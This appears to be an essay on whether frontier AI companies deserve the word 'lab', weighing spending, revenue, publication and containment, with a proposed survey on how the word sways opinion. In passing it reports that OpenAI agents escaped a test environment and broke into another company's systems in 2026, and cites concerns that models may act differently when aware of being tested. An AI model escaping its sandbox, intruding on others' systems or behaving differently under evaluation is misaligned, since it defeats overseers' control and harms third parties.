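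Kat Woods liked "lab" because it made her think of mad scientists and of something escaping, which she thought could help people who want to warn the public about AI. Someone replied that biosafety and nuclear weapons laboratories have a frightening reputation, but "computer labs" do not. Seventeen months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems, which gave her association with escape a real example.

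Elon Musk, whose own company competes with the others, also rejects the word. In a podcast quoted in the thread in February 2026, he called a lab "a sort of quasi-communist thing at universities" and asked to see the companies' incorporation documents. But Bell Telephone Laboratories was incorporated too, so legal form can't settle the question unless we are prepared to say that it was not a lab.

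I expect most people to conclude that these companies contain labs. Even sawyer says that many people could correctly claim to work at a lab inside a frontier AI company. The novelist Sloan (2026) agrees in *You don't have to tell them “labs”*, but doubts that any of these labs is as removed from practical work as Bell Labs was. He also thinks that Safe Superintelligence, which set out to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence, may be only a lab.

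### Other names for the same companies

| Term | Who uses it | What puts a company in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | California's SB 53 | Training a model above a computing threshold, or starting to |
| Provider | The EU's AI Act | Developing a model, or having one developed, and putting it on the market under its own name |
| AI research and development public benefit corporation | SpaceX's prospectus, describing Anthropic | Its work and its legal form |
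| Lab | News reports | Usually, training leading models |
| Model lab | The AI trade | Researching and selling models |
| Agent lab | The AI trade | Researching and selling agents |

A company can fit one of the two legal terms but not the other. If Safe Superintelligence trained an enormous model and released nothing, it would be a "frontier developer" in California but probably not a "provider" in Europe. Neither term depends on whether the company is trying to discover anything, which is sensible because a regulator would otherwise have to judge the company's motives.

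The description in SpaceX's prospectus comes from a passage, quoted in Willison (2026), about Anthropic agreeing to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing. Three months earlier, Musk, who runs SpaceX, had insisted that such companies were corporations that maximize revenue. The two descriptions are compatible, since a corporation can do research and development and also maximize revenue.

The companies mostly avoid "lab" in their formal descriptions. OpenAI has long called itself an "AI research and deployment company", and Anthropic an "AI safety and research company". Anthropic's legal purpose doesn't mention research. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes it as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". The prospectus defines this as the "Company Purpose", a term that appears 42 times in 318 pages, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its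 goal is to help humanity* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic wants to claim a big mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

This makes me doubt that marketing explains much of the word's survival, though staff do use it. Bill Peebles called OpenAI a "research lab" in his farewell message. Journalists may often use it just to avoid repeating "company". *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang, 2026) calls Anthropic an "AI lab", an "AI startup" and a company. *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (The Irish Times, 2026) calls Anthropic an "AI firm" and OpenAI an "AI lab", though both sell much the same thing.

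*The Agent Labs Thesis*, published in Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, distinguishes model labs such as OpenAI from agent labs such as Cursor, which began with a product and trained its own models later. It rejects the term "neolab", which a journalist coined for startups that pursue research ideas OpenAI and Anthropic have overlooked. It argues for keeping the word "lab" for agent companies because they need fast experimentation "in the actual scientific sense, not just the tax accounting one". Selling is part of the definition of both model labs and agent labs, so in this usage "lab" no longer implies a contrast with business.

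Agent labs and model labs now overlap. Cursor, the leading example of an agent lab, belongs to SpaceX and has helped to train Grok 4.5, so it is also part of a model lab. Claude Code was already hard to classify, and the newsletter called it an agent lab within a model lab.

Some of the people who write most about these companies have changed their terms. LessWrong's *Frontier AI Companies*, a page that collects posts on the subject, was titled "AI Frontier Labs" until someone called that "a bad name". The page still lists "frontier lab" and "AI lab" as alternatives, presumably because people still use them.

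### Four tests

Whether a company deserves to be called a lab could depend on what it spends money on, what people pay it for, whether others can check its findings, or how it contains hazards. I'll mostly use Anthropic as the example, because it has published the fullest accounts.

Anthropic's spending supports the word "lab". At least two-thirds of its computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. The case is weaker if we count all spending. Revenue plus the operating loss implies total costs of about $17 billion, of which computing for those three purposes made up at least 35 per cent. Adding researchers' pay would raise the share, but the accounts don't show by how much.

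Much of this work is development, though. Epoch AI estimates that inference took only 28 per cent of OpenAI's computing. The rest included training the models OpenAI was selling and preparing their successors, so the estimate doesn't support Latent Space's conclusion that the vast majority of the company's resources went to "unpublished fundamental research". Still, Bell Labs also did mostly development, so a company can do a lot of it and still be called a lab.

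What people pay for favours "company", since Anthropic lives on usage fees and subscriptions. With the revenue and operating losses in CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), we can work out how much of the company's operating costs its customers covered:

$$\frac{\text{revenue}}{\text{revenue}+\text{operating loss}}.$$

The figure was 11 per cent in 2024, 36 per cent in 2025 and 96 per cent in the first half of 2026. In 2024 investors supported the company much as a foundation might support a research institute, except that they hoped for a return.

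Whether "lab" fits a company depends on whether it is trying to make money, as well as on its revenue. TechCrunch's *A new test for AI labs* proposes a five-level scale of how hard companies that build their own foundation models are trying to make money. It suggests that some of the new ones could "putter around doing interesting research". By this test, Safe Superintelligence looks like a lab for now, and Anthropic clearly doesn't.

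The results on the third test, whether findings are published and checkable, are mixed. Anthropic publishes a lot about what goes on inside its models but little about how it trains them, and outsiders can't repeat most of its large experiments. The organisations that sawyer lists as real AI labs, including METR, Redwood Research and all academic groups, generally exist to publish. But this is a demanding standard for the word "lab", since a nuclear weapons laboratory is still a laboratory even though it keeps its most important findings secret.

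Containment is the test that frontier developers fail most clearly, as the escapes of 2026 showed. Anthropic says in its prospectus, as quoted by Hindustan Times, that models' possible awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety, and that unexpected abilities may go unnoticed until after release. Unlike a biologist who tries to keep a dangerous virus in the building, a frontier developer studies a model partly so that millions of people can use it.

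A laboratory that leaks is still a laboratory. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a site at Pirbright in England, where a research institute and a commercial vaccine maker both worked with the virus and shared a drainage system. Investigators traced the outbreak to the site but could not say for certain which of the two was responsible. People faulted the unrepaired drains, but nobody concluded that the institute was not a real laboratory.

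The tests also give different results when applied to parts of a company. Anthropic had separate heads of product, engineering and science in November 2025, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). That division makes it look easy to identify which part of the company is the lab.

| Test | Anthropic as a whole | Researchers who study the models | Teams that train the models | Sales and serving |
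|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main spending | Research and development is the largest use of computing | Research | Mostly development | Running the service |
| What people pay for | Answers and subscriptions | Nothing directly | The resulting model | Answers and subscriptions |
| Published and checkable | Partly | Often published, harder to repeat | Seldom | Hardly any findings |
| Hazards contained | No | Easier with saved weights than with active agents | Not reliably in 2026 | Safeguards, with public access by design |

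The word "lab" best fits the researchers who study finished models, and it doesn't fit the sales staff at all. The teams that train the models are harder to classify because their work is both research and product development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, guided the long-term research agenda and also oversaw the development of the foundation models, so he was partly in charge of making the product. These companies contain labs, but nobody can say exactly which parts of a company belong to the lab.

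When naming the whole company, I would give most weight to what people pay for, because whoever pays strongly influences what the managers do next. At Anthropic, that is now mostly customers, along with shareholders who expect more customers. Secrecy and poor containment are reasons to criticise a laboratory, but they don't show that it is something else. Spending on research doesn't settle the matter either, because drug companies also spend heavily on research and most English speakers call them companies. "Lab" remains a good word for the researchers who study the models, but "frontier developer" or "frontier AI company" is clearer for the whole.

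### Whether the word changes how people judge

This would matter more if "lab" made people trust these companies or want weaker rules for them. Neither sawyer nor Sloan cites evidence that it does, and nobody who replied on the forum did either. David Moss, who commented there, said the question "seems testable". He expected "labs" to produce more favourable judgements, including about safety and responsibility, but added that people's intuitions about such things aren't very reliable.

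The experiment would be simple. Researchers could give people the same paragraph about OpenAI, with "AI lab" in half of the copies and "AI company" in the rest, and ask whether the government should have to approve large training runs. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares who say yes. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. If 50 per cent of one group and 55 per cent of the other would say yes, $n$ is about 1,560, so the survey would need a little over 3,100 people. That is affordable for a polling company, let alone a frontier developer.

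One survey wouldn't settle the question for every audience. People who talk about these companies all day may no longer notice the word's connotations, and sawyer admits to thinking of OpenAI whenever someone says "lab" without explanation. A legislator new to the term might react quite differently. The word doesn't seem to stop journalists from being critical. The Los Angeles Times column calls Anthropic "the big artificial intelligence lab" in its first sentence, then mostly explains why readers shouldn't rely on the company's good intentions.
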